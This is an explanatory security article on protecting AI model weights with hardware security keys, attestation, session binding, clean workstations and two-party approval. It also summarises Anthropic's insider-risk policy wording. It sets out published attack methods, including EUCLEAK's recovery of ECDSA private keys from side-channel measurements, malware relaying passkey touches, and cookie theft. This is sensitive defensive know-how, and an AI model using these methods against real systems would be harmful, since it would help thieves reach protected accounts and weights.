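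Later logins also contain no attestation. The 37 bytes of authenticator data in an ordinary login have no room for a model number, and the authenticator signs them with the passkey's private key, not the attestation key. The signature proves only possession of the same private key. The service can infer that the approved device is still in use only because the key shouldn't be able to leave it. If someone extracts the key, logins made with it elsewhere will look just as valid to the service.

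### Identifying a single device

Basic attestation can't distinguish the researcher's security key from one of the same model that an attacker bought in a shop. Enterprise attestation can, because its certificate contains a serial number that is unique to the device within its model. W3C requires this number to survive a factory reset.

Enterprise attestation lets a service receive a key's serial number. The FIDO Alliance allows it in keys sold directly to an organisation but not in keys certified for consumers. In one mode, the manufacturer builds a fixed list of RP IDs into the key, and only those services may receive the serial number. In the other, a browser or operating system managed by the organisation decides which services may receive it.

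The first mode doesn't depend on how each laptop is configured, but nobody can change the list afterwards. A lab that orders keys for weights.lab.example and later renames the service must buy new keys to keep enterprise attestation. The second mode avoids this problem but relies on the managed computer. That reliance is acceptable if registration happens only at a supervised desk.

### An enrolment policy for the example lab

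A policy for the lab at https://weights.lab.example could read as follows:

1. Buy security keys directly from the manufacturer, with enterprise attestation enabled for weights.lab.example. Record each serial number on delivery.
2. Approve models by AAGUID. Require FIDO certification at L3 or higher, and reject any model or firmware version with a known way to extract keys.
3. Give each researcher two keys in person, after checking an identity document against the staff record. Record who received which serial numbers.
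4. Register both keys at the enrolment desk, on a computer used for nothing else. The researcher sets a PIN of at least six digits that nobody else sees.
5. Accept a registration only if the certificate chain leads to the manufacturer's root, the model and firmware are approved, and the serial number belongs to a key issued to this researcher. The user verification flag must be set and both backup flags must be clear.
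6. Before the researcher leaves, have them log in with each key on a second computer.
7. Store the complete attestation with its certificates and the date. Check the FIDO Metadata Service every day for changes to the status of approved models.
8. Notify the researcher and the security team whenever a key is added or removed, through a channel that played no part in the change.
9. Suspend a lost or damaged key immediately. Issue its replacement at the desk, after the researcher has logged in with the remaining key.
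10. When a researcher leaves or no longer needs access, delete the public keys from the service first, then collect the devices.

Some of these rules are stricter than the standards require. NIST requires a notice through an independent channel and recommends that users have at least two means of logging in, but it allows people to add keys remotely. One permitted method uses a code, valid for up to ten minutes, to link a key on one computer to an account open on another. NIST warns that an attacker may trick someone into entering or revealing that code. The lab can avoid this problem by not offering remote registration.

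### Swapping the key during registration

Basic attestation doesn't prevent an attacker from substituting a different public key at registration. In W3C's example, malicious code on the registration page replaces the researcher's public key and attestation with genuine ones from the attacker's own security key. The service will accept them if that security key is an approved model.

The attacker then has to alter every later login too, because the service has stored the attacker's public key and the researcher's own device will otherwise fail. A login on a second, clean computer would therefore expose the swap, which is why the policy includes step 6.

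Enterprise attestation makes the swap much harder, because the attacker needs the specific device that the lab issued to that researcher. This protection depends on accurate records of who was issued which key. A dishonest employee at the enrolment desk could assign a spare key to a researcher's account and keep it. The notice in step 8 gives the researcher a chance to object.

### When the manufacturer's keys leak

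Attestation also depends on secrets that the lab doesn't control. An attacker who compromises a certificate authority can issue certificates for fake devices. The attestation keys inside genuine devices remain safe, so a manufacturer that kept a record of their public keys can certify them again under a new authority. Some websites have a policy of rejecting revoked certificates. W3C recommends that these websites also remove the passkeys that were registered through the compromised authority after the date of the compromise, or stop treating them as attested. To do this, a website must have stored the certificates at registration.

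The loss of an attestation private key can be worse, because an attacker who has one can create a passkey in ordinary software and sign a statement that it is in approved hardware. The authority has to revoke the certificate, and the manufacturer may have to install new attestation keys in devices it has already sold. W3C warns that if the manufacturer can't do this, websites may be unable to trust any further attestation from those devices.

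Either event puts new registrations at risk, but doesn't let the attacker log in to an existing account, because the attestation key can't sign for passkeys that people have already registered. A lab with a serial number and an issue record for every passkey can check each one by hand, without having to guess when the compromise began.

### EUCLEAK

In September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that a supposedly non-exportable private key could be extracted from a YubiKey 5Ci, one of Yubico's YubiKey 5 security keys. The flaw was in a cryptographic library by Infineon, which also made the chip.

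The attack uses a property of ECDSA, the signature algorithm that these devices normally use for FIDO logins. For each signature, the device picks a secret random number k, called a nonce. It computes a number r from k, and then

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

where h is a hash of the message, d is the private key and N is a public constant. The signature is the pair (r, s). Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation and calculate the private key:

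d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

Infineon's library computed k⁻¹, the inverse of the signing nonce, with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions. The time each step took depended on the numbers involved. Roche held a probe just above the chip, recorded its electromagnetic emissions during signing, and worked out the steps from the timing. Infineon had multiplied the nonce by a random number to disguise it, but the random number was too short.

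The attack takes skill and preparation. Roche's project ran for two years, with long pauses, and began on a programmable smart card with a similar chip, where he could choose the private key. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey he used a more expensive oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, though he was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. The attacker has to open the plastic case and then take measurements for a few minutes. The calculation took about 24 hours, and Roche estimated that more engineering could bring it below one hour. Each website has its own key, so the attacker must repeat the measurements for each one.

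This was a large improvement on earlier work. In 2021, Roche's company, NinjaLab, needed about ten hours with Google's Titan security key to extract keys from it. The Titan used a chip from another manufacturer. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced the newer attack after receiving a request in late 2024.

All YubiKey 5 devices with firmware below version 5.7 are vulnerable. Yubico replaced Infineon's library with its own in version 5.7, released in May 2024. Owners can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so the only complete fix is a new device. Roche also listed Infineon's TPMs as affected, so a lab wouldn't necessarily have avoided the flaw by using the chips in its laptops. The flaw had existed for 14 years and gone unnoticed in about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. FIDO's L3 and L3+ rely partly on such evaluations,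 and measuring emissions is one of the attacks that L3 is supposed to withstand.

The German technology news site heise reports in *Yubikey cloning attack* that the flaw has a severity score of 4.9 out of 10, or medium risk. That seems right for most users, because a phisher can't measure a device in somebody's pocket, and Roche stressed that a vulnerable YubiKey is still safer than none. A lab with valuable weights has more to fear from an attacker who can enter an office or a hotel room. The PIN helps here, because a service that requires user verification won't accept signatures made without it, and the attacker needs the device to produce such signatures to steal the key.

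Insiders are harder to guard against because a researcher has the device, the PIN and as much time as they like. If the key is vulnerable, they could make a copy for someone else and keep the original, so checking serial numbers would not reveal the copying. Opening the key to copy it might leave visible damage to its casing, which they might have to explain.

Roche suggested locking the account when the signature counter reveals a clone. But if an attacker logs in with the clone first, the counter reveals it only when the real user next logs in. An attacker who uses the clone on Friday evening might have until Monday morning, long enough to copy several terabytes over a fast connection.

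The flaw may also threaten attestation. If a vulnerable device signs its attestations with the same library, an attacker could buy one, open it and extract the attestation key shared by its whole batch. The attacker could then make software passkeys that appear to be held in that model. A lab should remove vulnerable versions from its approved list and also replace the vulnerable devices it owns. If the attestation certificate includes a firmware version, the service can enforce the list automatically. Requiring enterprise attestation would also help, because certificates from retail devices have no serial number.

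### Lost keys and the help desk

Account recovery can undo these protections, because an attacker who persuades the lab to register a new key doesn't have to steal the old one. NIST allows even an AAL3 account to be recovered with two recovery codes obtained in different ways, unless the person originally proved their identity at the highest level, which includes an attended, on-site session. For example, the user could combine a code printed at enrolment with one sent by email, which is valid for up to 24 hours. NIST also lets organisations offer other methods, such as a conversation with a support agent, if they have analysed and documented the risk.

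These rules serve agencies with many users, some of whom can't easily visit an office. They are too weak for access to model weights. A thief who finds the printed code in a desk drawer and controls the researcher's email account could register a new security key. If the lab requires attestation, the key must be an approved model, but the thief may be able to buy one in a shop. Enterprise attestation would stop the thief, unless the help desk also mails replacement keys.

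For people who proved their identity at the highest level, NIST requires a biometric comparison with the sample taken at the on-site session. The example lab can use a simpler check, comparing the researcher's face with a staff photograph at the enrolment desk before it replaces both keys. The help desk can suspend a key after a phone call, since a false report only causes delay, but it cannot add a key. NIST similarly notes that failing to cancel a compromised key is usually worse than cancelling a good one by mistake.

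The drawback is that a researcher who loses both keys while travelling can't reach the weights until they return. This would be hard to sustain with thousands of users, but it is much more practical if the lab has cut access to a few dozen people, as some of the experts RAND interviewed recommended.

### Objections to attestation

Privacy is one good reason to avoid attestation on the public web. W3C warns that attestation keys and certificates can be used to track people or link their accounts on different websites. Sharing an attestation key across a batch of authenticators reduces this risk, but enterprise attestation gives up that protection by design.

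Attestation can also shut out new manufacturers. W3C lists among WebAuthn's benefits that people can choose their own authenticator and use it with any number of websites. If large websites accepted only a few approved models, people would lose that choice, and a small company with a good product might never get onto the lists. Synced passkeys are another difficulty because they move between devices, so a certificate has no single piece of hardware to describe. NIST says that services for the general public should not block authenticators that lack attestation.

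These objections are much weaker when a lab buys the keys for its own researchers. The researchers use the keys for work, and the lab already knows who they are. Restricting the serial number to one RP ID prevents other websites from receiving it. The researchers don't lose a choice of authenticator they would otherwise have had, and the lab doesn't want synced passkeys for this purpose anyway.

Dependence on one supplier remains a problem even for an employer. If every researcher has the same authenticator model and someone finds a way to extract its keys, the lab must replace every device at once or accept the risk while it waits for delivery. Approving a second model would help only if the two differ internally. Roche's attack worked on a Feitian smart card as well as on the YubiKey because both used Infineon's library. The lab should compare chips and cryptographic libraries as well as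 brands when it chooses a second supplier.

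## Why a compromised workstation can use a genuine passkey

A security key takes its requests from whatever computer the researcher plugs it into. The computer tells the key which website is requesting the login, and a simple key has no screen where the researcher could check this. A lab that buys good keys, registers them in person and chooses its RP ID carefully has dealt with fake websites, but an intruder on a researcher's laptop can still use the genuine key. This is the main argument for concentrating on the workstation and the session, since an attacker who wants the weights will probably go after the laptop once phishing stops working.

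The FIDO Alliance's Security Reference sets out the goals, assumptions and known threats of the FIDO protocols, and W3C refers readers of the WebAuthn standard to it. The Reference assumes (SA-4) that the user's device and the applications involved in a login "act as trustworthy agents of the user". If malicious code runs on the device, the Alliance writes, "only very limited guarantees can be made". Code with operating-system privileges can always bypass the barriers between programs and get into encrypted connections. Code with only the user's account rights can probably get into those connections too, so an attacker may not need administrator rights.

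### Six classes of attack

The FIDO Alliance defines six classes of attack that let someone impersonate a user. AC1 to AC4 are scalable, meaning attacking one more victim takes almost no extra effort. AC5 and AC6 take manual work on each victim.

| Class | Scalable? | What the attacker needs | Example at the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | Yes | Nothing on the user's device | A fake login page |
| AC2 | Yes | One attack on the authenticator, then no further contact | Malware that copies private keys out of a flawed authenticator model |
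| AC3 | Yes | The user or the device, every time | Malware that obtains a touch for the attacker's own login |
| AC4 | Yes | A session that the user has opened | Malware that copies a session token |
| AC5 | No | One hands-on attack on the authenticator, then no further contact | Opening a borrowed security key to extract its private key |
| AC6 | No | The user or the device, by hand, every time | Borrowing a key and its PIN for each login |

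The outsider with the fake login page is attempting an AC1 attack. The Alliance's threat table marks lookalike websites as AC3, but phishing appears in its definition of AC1. The outsider who controls the laptop can attempt either an AC3 or an AC4 attack. The dishonest researcher fits none of the six classes, because they log in under their own name and impersonate nobody. They would fit a class only if they extracted their own private key for someone else, which is AC5.

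An attack from any one class is enough to impersonate a user, and the Alliance expects attackers to shift to other classes once defenses against AC1 are common. Its distinction between scalable and manual attacks matters less for model weights than for a bank with millions of customers, because an attacker may need only one victim with the right access and can put a lot of manual work into that target.

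### Obtaining a touch for the attacker's login

The FIDO Alliance's threat table includes a malicious program that replaces the browser and an application that communicates directly with the security key. Either can request a signature from any passkey on the device if it supplies the right RP ID. The key still requires a touch and the PIN, so the software has to wait until the researcher logs in, which may well happen every morning.

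Malware on the researcher's workstation can carry out a relay attack that Guan and colleagues found. When the researcher next expects to use the key, the attacker starts a login at the weights service from another computer, and the malware has the key sign the challenge from that login instead. An uncompromised browser would stop a relay from a fake website by reporting the site's real address, but here the attacker controls the software that reports the address.

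All of the passkey's guarantees still hold. The signature covers the origin https://weights.lab.example and goes to that address, so origin binding is intact. The private key has stayed inside the device. The attestation from enrolment is still accurate, because an approved security key made the signature. The service can correctly conclude that the researcher's key signed its challenge, but the signed data doesn't show which computer will use the session.

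The touch is useful only if software can't supply it. In 2026, Dirk-jan Mollema, who studies Microsoft's login service Entra ID, showed that software sometimes can. Windows Hello for Business, Microsoft's built-in login for company laptops, usually keeps its private key in the laptop's security chip, the TPM, from which it can't be exported. But *Pass-the-Passkey Bypasses MFA Without Breaking FIDO2* reports that a program with few privileges in a signed-in session could use the key to log in to Entra ID without a fresh PIN or fingerprint. HYPR, a company that sells login products, describes the finding the same way. This is a good reason to prefer a separate security key with its own button for access to weights.

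### Using the session after an honest login

An intruder can also wait for the user to log in and then take over the session. In the FIDO Alliance's table, this attacker does so by abusing the secure connection or the session identifier. The Alliance's remedy is to have the user confirm and sign a specific transaction, which is closer to an approval rule than to a login.

The intruder may copy the session token and use it on another machine. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, three Google employees, write in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that malware can read the files and memory where browsers keep their cookies. They conclude that software alone can't reliably prevent this on any operating system. Programs built for the purpose, such as LummaC2, collect cookies from infected computers, and criminals trade or sell the access those cookies provide.

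Alternatively, the intruder can leave the token where it is and send requests from the laptop. The weights service receives requests that carry the right user's token and come from the right machine on an approved network. A rule that rejects requests from outside network locations, like Anthropic's, stops an intruder who has only copied the token, but not one who works through the laptop.

Passkeys offer no protection in either case, because the login took place exactly as the researcher intended.

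### What a security key still protects

Malware can't copy the private key out of a security key, so, as the FIDO Alliance notes, a user may regain full control of their passkeys by removing the malware. That isn't enough with a password, because the attacker already has a copy. An attacker using a passkey also has to return to the laptop for each login, which gives the lab more chances to notice.

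Berladskyy and Aßmuth replaced KeePassXC, a password manager that keeps passkeys in software, with a modified version that always produced a key pair they already knew. After the test user registered a passkey with a Google account, the researchers could log in to that account from elsewhere. A service that requires attestation from hardware keys would have rejected this passkey because it was created in software.

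Synced passkeys offer less protection. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that malware could extract all of a user's synced passkeys from Google Password Manager in a form the attacker could share or sell. The attack relies on a master secret that, according to HYPR, Google can't replace or revoke after exposure. Android Authority points out that all of Unit 42's attacks need malware on the victim's Windows PC. A phisher therefore can't use them, but an intruder on a workstation already meets that condition.

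Even with a device-bound passkey, cleaning the laptop is not enough, because a session that the attacker opened on another machine continues until it expires or the lab revokes it. The lab can't recover weights that the attacker has already copied, but it should end all of the researcher's sessions, revoke any SSH certificates issued during the intrusion and check that nobody has registered an extra key. The malware may also have recorded the PIN, so the researcher should change it in case somebody later steals the device.

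### Experiments with hostile software

In *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2*, Tarun Kumar Yadav and Kent Seamons built a malicious browser extension for Chrome and Firefox that altered passkey requests and replies, and demonstrated their attacks on ten popular websites. Extensions are add-ons such as ad blockers, and many can read and change the pages a user visits. Of 246,345 Chrome extensions available in January 2021, 47% had enough permissions to do the same if an attacker took them over. Of these, 404 had more than a million users each.

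They also looked for real attacks by selecting 155 extensions that looked capable of interfering with passkeys, from 152,526 downloaded in September 2022, and running them against a test login. None attacked the login. This is reassuring for the general public, but an attacker who wants one lab's weights could write an extension for that lab alone, which a survey of the public store would probably miss.

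Yadav and Seamons asked 20 computer science students to log in to GitHub with a security key while the extension added a login to the bank Chase. The browser's first prompt named chase.com. One participant had a technical problem, and the other 19 all touched the key twice and completed both logins. Only one noticed the bank's name during the login, and continued anyway. Two more saw it when they repeated the task after being asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Nine blamed the second touch on a poor press or a glitch. Participants had been warned to watch for attacks, so staff at an AI lab would probably notice this one less often during ordinary work.

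In an online survey of 80 people, none suspected an attack when a key worked only at the second touch, or when shown the error message that GitHub displays if the signature counter suggests a cloned key. Respondents suggested dust, a faulty USB port or a server error. A lab should send such warnings to its security team as well as to the researcher.

*Breaching Security Keys without Root* (Mahdad, Jubur and Saxena, 2024) describes malware that tricks users into approving a hidden login with their own security key. Windows shows a message naming the website and the browser before the key lights up, and it allows only one request at a time, which had blocked earlier attacks. The malware, which needs no administrator rights, suppresses the user's own login, starts the hidden one and covers the Windows message with a false copy. In a user study, participants approved about 95.55% of the logins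 to a service other than the one they had chosen. The paper also demonstrates the attack on real services, including Google and Twitter, with YubiKeys and Google's Titan keys.

A PIN doesn't prevent this, because the user expects to log in and types it. The attack can also do more damage than a stolen session, because the attacker's session continues after the user logs out and can be on a more sensitive service than the one the user was opening. A researcher who thinks they're logging in to the lab's wiki could give the attacker a session on the weights service.

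Both studies used consumer websites, so neither reliably shows how often the attacks would succeed against trained researchers at a lab. But training can't make the prompt trustworthy when the attacker controls what appears on the screen.

In *Pass-the-Passkey Family of Attacks*, Grafnetter (2026) found a weakness that didn't require a new touch. Windows 11 wrote complete login assertions, including those from hardware devices such as YubiKeys, to an event log that unprivileged users could read, in some cases remotely. Microsoft's Entra ID also failed to reject replayed assertions, so an attacker could combine the two flaws to take over privileged accounts. Microsoft may have fixed them since.

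The private keys stayed safe, and Grafnetter remarks that "the surrounding software offers far easier targets". Checking a WebAuthn assertion takes 25 steps, and Microsoft made serious mistakes even though it helped write the standard. A lab that builds its own weights service should test whether the service rejects challenges that have already been used, have expired or were issued for a different session.

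### Security keys that remote machines can reach

The compromised computer can also be a remote one that the researcher connects to. Remote desktop software can pass WebAuthn requests from the remote machine to a security key on the local one, so that the researcher can log in to websites from the remote desktop. Grafnetter showed that some attacks also work from a compromised remote host or virtual machine.

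In its security considerations, W3C warns about letting a remote machine use a security key. A key that communicates only over USB or Bluetooth is hard to misuse from far away, because the attacker needs a device within range. With remote access, people "can be tricked into authorizing remotely initiated malicious requests", even though the key checks for a touch. When a third party relays the messages, the client also has to trust that party to enforce the rule that each passkey works only for its own site.

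Researchers often work on remote machines, so this matters to an AI lab. The simplest precaution is to disable security key forwarding in remote desktop software, just as one would disable agent forwarding in SSH. If researchers need to reach the weights service from a remote desktop, the lab should protect that machine to the same standard as the workstation.

### Shorter sessions and fresh touches

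The easiest remedy is to end sessions sooner. If a token expires after an hour, an attacker who copied it in the morning can't use it in the evening. An inactivity limit also closes sessions that a researcher has forgotten about.

Short sessions protect much less against an intruder who stays on the laptop. Malware can send requests to keep a session from looking idle, and whenever the researcher logs in again, the intruder gets another hour. Over a one-gigabit line, eight hours are enough to copy a 1.6-terabyte model twice. The service also has to cut off running transfers when the session ends, or a download that began in the last minute could continue for hours.

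Some actions are sensitive enough to need a fresh touch of the key even during a session. If the service requires one before it releases a weights file, malware can't start a download while the researcher is at home. It has to wait and disguise its request as something the researcher expects. The experiments suggest that people readily touch a key again when they think the first attempt failed. A lab should therefore keep these requests rare, since a researcher who touches the key 30 times a day is unlikely to question another request.

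### Device Bound Session Credentials

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is a proposed web standard, developed by Google with Microsoft's help, that makes a stolen cookie useless on another machine. At the example lab it would work like this:

1. The researcher logs in with the security key, and the weights service asks the browser to start a bound session.
2. Chrome creates a new key pair for this session. On Windows, the TPM protects the private key, which nobody can export.
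3. Chrome sends the public key to the service, which records it and issues a cookie with a short life, perhaps a few minutes.
4. The browser sends this cookie with each request in the normal way.
5. When the cookie expires, Chrome proves to the service that it still holds the private key, and the service issues a new cookie.

A thief who copies the cookie can use it only until it expires, because renewing it requires the private key in the researcher's laptop. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in session theft for the Google sessions that DBSC protected, but give no figures.

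Google announced Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in April 2024. *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026) gave notice of the release in February 2026. *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* (Rubery) gives Chrome 145 as the first version with the feature, but Google's security blog gave Chrome 146 in April and said that macOS would follow in an upcoming release. *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (Google, 2026) announced on 28 May that the feature was generally available in Chrome on Windows and on by default for Google Workspace users.

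That default protects only Google's own sessions. To protect the weights service, the lab has to add the registration and refresh steps to its own server. It also needs another way to protect researchers whose browser or operating system doesn't support DBSC, and command-line tools, which don't use browser cookies. If researchers log in through a company-wide page, binding the session on that page doesn't automatically bind the one on the weights service. Google is working on an extension for this case.

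An intruder on the laptop can still send requests through the browser, which renews the cookie as usual. DBSC is also vulnerable to malware that is present before the login. For privacy, the browser sends the server no attestation, so the service can't verify that the private key is in a TPM. In principle, the malware could register a key that the attacker holds on another computer, and the service would then bind the session to that computer. Google plans to let websites bind a session to a key they already trust, such as one in a hardware security key, which should make this much harder.

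### Tokens tied to a TLS key

A related method protects every request instead of each renewal. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, normally only the server proves its identity with a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client also does so, using its own certificate and private key. The weights service can record the client's certificate when it issues a token and accept the token only over a connection that uses the same certificate. The FIDO Alliance lists channel binding, a broader version of this idea, as an optional security measure.

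With this method, a copied token never works on another machine, whereas DBSC leaves it usable for a few minutes. The method works for command-line tools as well as browsers. The lab can issue the certificates when it sets up a laptop, after checking that the private key is in the TPM, so malware can't substitute its own key at login. The drawback is that administrators have to renew the certificates and make sure that any server between the laptop and the weights service preserves the check.

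Malware on the laptop can usually open a connection with the same certificate, because the TPM signs for programs that run under the researcher's account. With either DBSC or TLS binding, the attacker therefore has to keep working through the laptop, where the lab can at least monitor the activity.

### Health checks and approved software

Device health checks are meant to keep a compromised laptop from getting a session. Before the service accepts a login, management software reports whether the laptop belongs to the lab, has an encrypted disk and current updates, and is running its security monitoring. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model, lists device health monitoring, managed laptop configurations and access rules that take context into account. Compromising employee devices is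 the first of the six routes to the weights that the company considered.

Health checks keep out personal computers and neglected laptops, which are probably the easiest to infect. They're weaker against malware that already controls the operating system, because the malware can alter the software that reports the laptop's health. A TPM can provide signed evidence of which software the laptop started with, which is much harder to forge. However, that evidence doesn't reveal a later attack on a running program or a malicious extension in an approved browser.

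Allowlisting is stricter because the laptop runs only programs on an approved list. If a researcher opens an infected attachment, the laptop shows an error message instead of running the malware. Anthropic combines allowlisting with software that detects suspicious behaviour, and says the combination blocks "less sophisticated malware". This modest claim fits the limited scope of the company's protections.

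An attacker can get around a list of approved programs by exploiting a flaw in one of them. The list is also harder to enforce for AI researchers because they write and run new code all day. If it includes Python, a malicious Python package can run under that approval, and AI agents that install packages and run commands for the researcher make this harder to control. Browser extensions need a separate, very short list, since the browser itself will be approved. The browser that researchers use for the weights service may not need any extensions.

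### A separate workstation

The most thorough of these remedies is a machine that researchers use only for work with the weights. It has no email, chat or general web browsing, and it can connect to little besides the weights service. The lab is trying to make the FIDO Alliance's assumption SA-4 true by removing most of the ways a laptop becomes untrustworthy. If the weights service refuses logins from every other machine, a phishing email opened on a researcher's ordinary laptop can't lead to a session on the service.

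A virtual machine on the everyday laptop is a poor substitute for a clean machine, because malware that controls the laptop can see the virtual machine's screen and record what the researcher types into it. It is safer to do the weights work on the clean machine and use email through a remote desktop that has no access to the security key.

Attackers still have some ways in. The machine needs updates and research code, and either could contain malware. Someone with access to the office could attach a tampered cable. An intruder can then wait for the user to touch the hardware key or use an open session, as on any other computer, although the restricted network makes it harder to send the weights out.

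A separate clean workstation is also inconvenient, because researchers have to switch between two computers and move code across under supervision. Some will look for shortcuts. The separation is hard to enforce for hundreds of people but reasonable for a few dozen. It doesn't stop a dishonest researcher from logging in to the clean workstation with their own key and copying the weights.

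## The case for requiring a second person's approval

If a researcher with access tries to steal the weights, their login is genuine and passes every check, so better hardware doesn't help. Supporters of dual authorisation conclude that no single person's login should be enough to reach the weights. A thief would then also have to find an accomplice, deceive a colleague or take over a colleague's account.

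Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a post from July 2023, called the requirement for a second person's approval "two-party control" and argued that advanced AI systems can't be secure without it. It cited vaults that open only when two people turn two keys, and similar review rules in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance. Under two-party control, nobody has standing access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted labs to apply this to every system that develops, trains, hosts or deploys a frontier model. It noted that large technology companies already use two-party control to defend against insiders and the most advanced attackers, and thought that even a young lab had the resources to adopt it.

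The rule also helps against outsiders. An intruder on one researcher's laptop can trick that researcher into touching a key, but still needs somebody else's approval.

### Which actions need two people

A lab that required two people at every step would get little work done, so it has to choose which steps need a second person. At SL3, RAND asks for more approvals where an action could do more damage. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Copying the full weights, for instance to set up a new data centre, requires approval each time from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Other sensitive actions must wait for a review by security staff, even if that takes a long time.

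RAND combines these approvals with limits on how many people have access. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that caps its output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may copy them. Everyone's permission lapses unless they renew it.

RAND considers it critical that nobody can get around the two-person rule for code. An emergency "force submit" option, or a way to edit the files directly, would let one person bypass it. Similarly, an administrator who can add names to the list of approvers, or enrol a spare security key under a colleague's name, can supply both approvals alone. Changes to the list and the enrolment records should therefore require two people as well.

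At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that handles the weights can take effect. An attacker who controls several employees' devices could otherwise propose a malicious change and approve it in the same night. The delay gives other people time to notice the change and block it.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the most demanding version of the rule in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for stopping the most capable states. Its rule AC-3(2) takes its basic text from NIST's catalogue of security controls, which leaves each organisation to list the actions that need two authorised people. Thiergart and colleagues want that list to focus on operations involving the most sensitive models and the cryptographic keys that protect them. They consider the rule particularly important because private companies have limited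 means of vetting staff against sophisticated adversaries. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian, a member of the most thoroughly vetted of five staff tiers. A related rule requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the hardened areas where the most sensitive systems run.

The draft allows two ways to enforce dual authorisation. In an approval workflow, a server counts the approvals, so whoever controls the server can skip the count. Split knowledge avoids this. Suppose the lab encrypts the weights with a key K. It generates a random string A of the same length, gives A to one custodian, and gives the other

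B = K ⊕ A

where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, so that A ⊕ B gives K again. Each share looks like random noise, and neither custodian learns anything about K from their own. The weakness is the machine that combines the shares, because it then holds the whole key. That machine should be the protected server that will run the model, not somebody's laptop.

### Anthropic's rule and its definition of an insider

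Anthropic's May 2025 report describes a working version of the rule. Any employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The company mainly claims that this system makes the takeover of any one user account less likely to expose the weights. The report also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do. That remark covers all the company's controls, but exceptions especially damage a two-person rule because a single one can let one person act alone again.

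The report is also careful about whom it promises to stop. It quotes Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework that ties the protection of each model to the model's capabilities. The version then in force put "internal employees" on the list of attackers to defend against, but a footnote divided them:

- Basic insider risk comes from an insider who has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights.
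- Sophisticated insider risk comes from an insider who has persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access.

The company promised robust controls against basic insiders and placed sophisticated ones out of scope, along with insiders compromised by a state.

Under these definitions, a new researcher who is allowed to request access is a sophisticated insider, while a skilled hacker in the finance department is a basic one. Everyone who can reach the weights through the two-person procedure is therefore in the group that Anthropic doesn't promise to stop. Two-party control can reduce the risk from this group without reducing it enough for Anthropic to vouch for the result, so its use there shouldn't be read as a claim that it stops a dishonest researcher.

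Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, amended the footnote to exclude all sophisticated and all state-compromised insiders, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

The new wording led to a public dispute on the forum LessWrong. Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude, Anthropic's model, in their data centres, so an espionage team at one of them, with an executive's backing, would have almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold the weights. Habryka thought that such a team could extract the weights without much difficulty, and that nobody would ordinarily call another company's staff "insiders".

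Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends the same protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May update dealt with the concern. Another Anthropic employee wrote that the scenario was out of scope. This employee read "insider" as anyone with authorised access, citing a US government definition, and doubted that executives at these companies would approve such a theft. The employee thought the policy was mainly meant to address individual terrorists and small groups at this level of capability.

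Habryka also estimated that the broad definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. The employee didn't believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, but admitted to not knowing why the footnote referred to access to "systems that process model weights" instead of to the weights themselves, and promised to push for clearer wording.

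The text supports Habryka's reading, because the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees". It is harder to judge whether the weights were at risk. One commenter described Amazon's server design, which gives the company's own operators no way to read customer data. The security firm NCC Group has reviewed that design. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. Dual authorisation doesn't address this risk, because a technician can open a server without submitting a request for a second person to approve.

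Another commenter pointed out that criminal groups typically break in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. If the exclusion covers a large share of technical staff, it's hard to see how the company can be well protected against those groups, which it promises to stop. The company must be treating hacked employees differently from dishonest ones. Two-party control is one of the few measures that work against both.

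Anthropic later rewrote the policy comprehensively in version 3.0 (February 2026), which introduced regular risk reports. The current version is 3.4, in force since 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). The company now uses the risk reports to describe which threats its security covers, and these still do not include sophisticated insiders.

### Putting the request into the signature

If an approver only has to click a button on a web page, an intruder who has taken over their session can click it too. A signature from the approver's passkey is stronger evidence that they approved the request. WebAuthn can already provide this signature, because the server chooses the challenge that the passkey signs. The challenge is normally a random number, but the weights service can calculate it from the details of a request, which ties the signature to that request.

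For the example lab, the record of a request might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Checkpoint 41, with a hash of the file | Using approval for a small test model to obtain the best one |
| Purpose | Study of internal activations | Approval without a stated reason |
| Destination | Interpretability cluster 2 | Sending the file to a laptop or an outside address |
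| Expiry | 18:00 today | Saving an approval for later |
| People | Staff numbers of requester and approver | Using a third person's signature |

The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The researcher submits the request. The service writes the record in a fixed format, so that the same details always produce the same bytes, and stores it.
2. For each of the two people, the service generates a new 32-byte random number and computes

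   challenge = SHA-256(record ‖ role ‖ random number)

   where the role is either "requester" or "approver".
3. The researcher reads the request on the screen, enters the PIN and touches the key, which signs the requester's challenge.
4. The approver opens the stored request on a different workstation, reads it and signs the approver's challenge with their own passkey.
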